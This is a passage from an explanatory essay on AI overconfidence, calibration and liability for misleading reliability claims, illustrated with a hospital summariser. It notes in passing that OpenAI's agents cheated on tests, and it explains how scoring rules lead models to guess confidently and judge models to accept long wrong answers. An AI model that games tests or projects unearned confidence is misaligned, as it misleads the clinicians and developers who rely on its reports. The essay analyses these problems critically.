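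Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with 34 for its short ones. Across the models, people picked out the right answer 54% of the time when they read long explanations and 57% of the time when they saw only about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The data favoured no real difference between these two rates.

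Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence. They had already shown people explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and they kept only the cases where the phrase fitted the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the simulation reused existing responses, it doesn't show what people would do after months of using a model whose wording always matched its confidence.

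The study's design may also explain part of the overconfidence. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so many were hard, and the two models answered only 55% and 50% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Participants who expected the models to be as accurate as they are in everyday use would have looked overconfident. It is harder to explain by design why participants were poor at picking out wrong answers. However, most knew little about the subjects, and a pharmacist reading a summary of medicines would probably do better.

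The remedy also depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that recent models were still overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A summariser that based its wording on such confidence scores would sound too sure about a record with three contradictory letters, where the doctor most needs a warning. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, gave more finely graded confidence estimates.

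### Why a model learns to guess

Part of the overconfidence may come from the way developers test and train models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews ten influential evaluations and finds that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. Most of the others mark answers as right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each can reliably answer 70 of the questions. On the remaining 30, one model guesses and gets six right, while the other responds that it doesn't know.

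| | Model that guesses | Model that admits it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 0 |
| Score without a penalty | 76 | 70 |
| Score with one point off for each wrong answer | 52 | 70 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model that guesses scores higher than one that doesn't, although a hospital would much prefer the one that doesn't. A developer who picks the version with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

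The same calculation applies to guessing as to cheating by OpenAI's agents. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *c* points and "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess is worth making when its chance of being right is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, any guess that could be right is worth making. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90% sure.

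Training can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. The model then learns to sound confident. Similarly, models that act as judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues also trusted long answers more.

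Penalties for wrong answers are a promising remedy if developers also report how often the model declines to answer. But a penalty works poorly at first on an overconfident model. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A model that assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right only 70% of the time will still answer, and will lose an average of 2 points each time. Repeated losses during training could correct this overconfidence, but a penalty used only in the final test would just reveal it.

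### Deception, negligence and misunderstanding

A company can give a false impression of reliability in three ways. In deception, it knows that its claim is false or will mislead people. In negligence, it doesn't know but would have found out with reasonable care. In an honest misunderstanding, it has taken reasonable care and people still draw the wrong conclusion.

Consumer law doesn't always separate deception from negligence. The FTC accused Workado of making a claim that was false, misleading or unsupported at the time, and any of these would have been enough. On the FTC's account, Workado was at least negligent, because the evidence against its claim was public. It was also dishonest if anybody at the company had read the students' other results, but the FTC's complaint doesn't establish whether anybody had. The order should make such knowledge easier to establish in future, because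 Workado must now keep any test result or complaint that casts doubt on its claims.

The Pieces settlement leaves the question open, since the company denied the allegations and no court ruled on them. Tesla's case is harder to treat as a misunderstanding. Tesla might not be much to blame if buyers misread the name "Autopilot", since aircraft autopilots also need a pilot. But the company also advertised a system that needed "no action" from the person in the driver's seat. Tesla could answer that this claim described what it had designed the system to do eventually, but few car buyers would read it that closely.

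Honest misunderstandings are common with language models because people judge them as they judge each other. A colleague who writes a clear, well-organised summary has usually read the notes carefully, so a doctor may assume the same of a model. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on this habit. Someone whose friend is fussy about grammar will also expect the friend to construct sentences well, without having asked about it. Such guesses can be badly wrong for a model because it may write perfect prose about a date it has misread.

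It makes sense to hold responsible whoever could have found the mistake most easily. In Workado's case, that was the company, which only had to read a web page. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it is also the developer, because only the developer can collect summaries from many hospitals. A single ward with fifty summaries a day would take more than 16 years to produce the 300,000 needed. But a hospital can detect a failure rate of 1% or 2% within weeks, and it knows its own records better than the developer does. It should therefore be held responsible if it uses a tool on faxes without first testing it on them. Paxton similarly said that hospitals must consider whether AI products are appropriate and train their staff.

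Test designers and the developers who train models to do well on their tests share responsibility for rewarding guesses. The doctor who reads the summary is usually the worst person to blame. A warning to check every answer shifts responsibility to the doctor, who has only the wording to go by, and Steyvers and colleagues showed that the wording helps little. The exception is a doctor who ignores a specific warning, such as one that the tool has found two conflicting dates.

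### When people trust a system too little

A developer who has read about these cases may decide to promise nothing and put a warning on everything. This can also harm patients through **disuse**, which means that people don't use a system that would help them.

Suppose doctors who search the full record in a hurry overlook an important medicine for 3% of patients, and doctors who use the summariser overlook one for 1%. Among 1,000 patients, that is 30 mistakes without the tool and 10 with it. If vague warnings persuade half of the doctors to stop using it, the hospital will have 20 mistakes, ten more than if they had all kept using it. Nobody will blame the warnings for those extra mistakes, which is one reason developers may prefer to understate reliability.

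Acting on warnings also takes time. If a doctor spends six minutes checking each of fifty summaries a day, the ward loses five hours. A notice on every summary that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't reduce this, because it doesn't identify which ones to check. If the tool marked the ten most doubtful summaries, and most of the mistakes were among them, the doctor could check only those ten, which would take an hour. Underconfidence on easy tasks, which Moore found, would waste some of that hour on correct summaries.

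Overstating reliability can also lead to disuse once people discover the overstatement. At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues tested, Epic's model gave about seven false alarms for every true one. Doctors who had expected far fewer might soon ignore all the alerts, including the true ones. A hospital that knew the figure in advance could have sent the alerts to a nurse for a first check.
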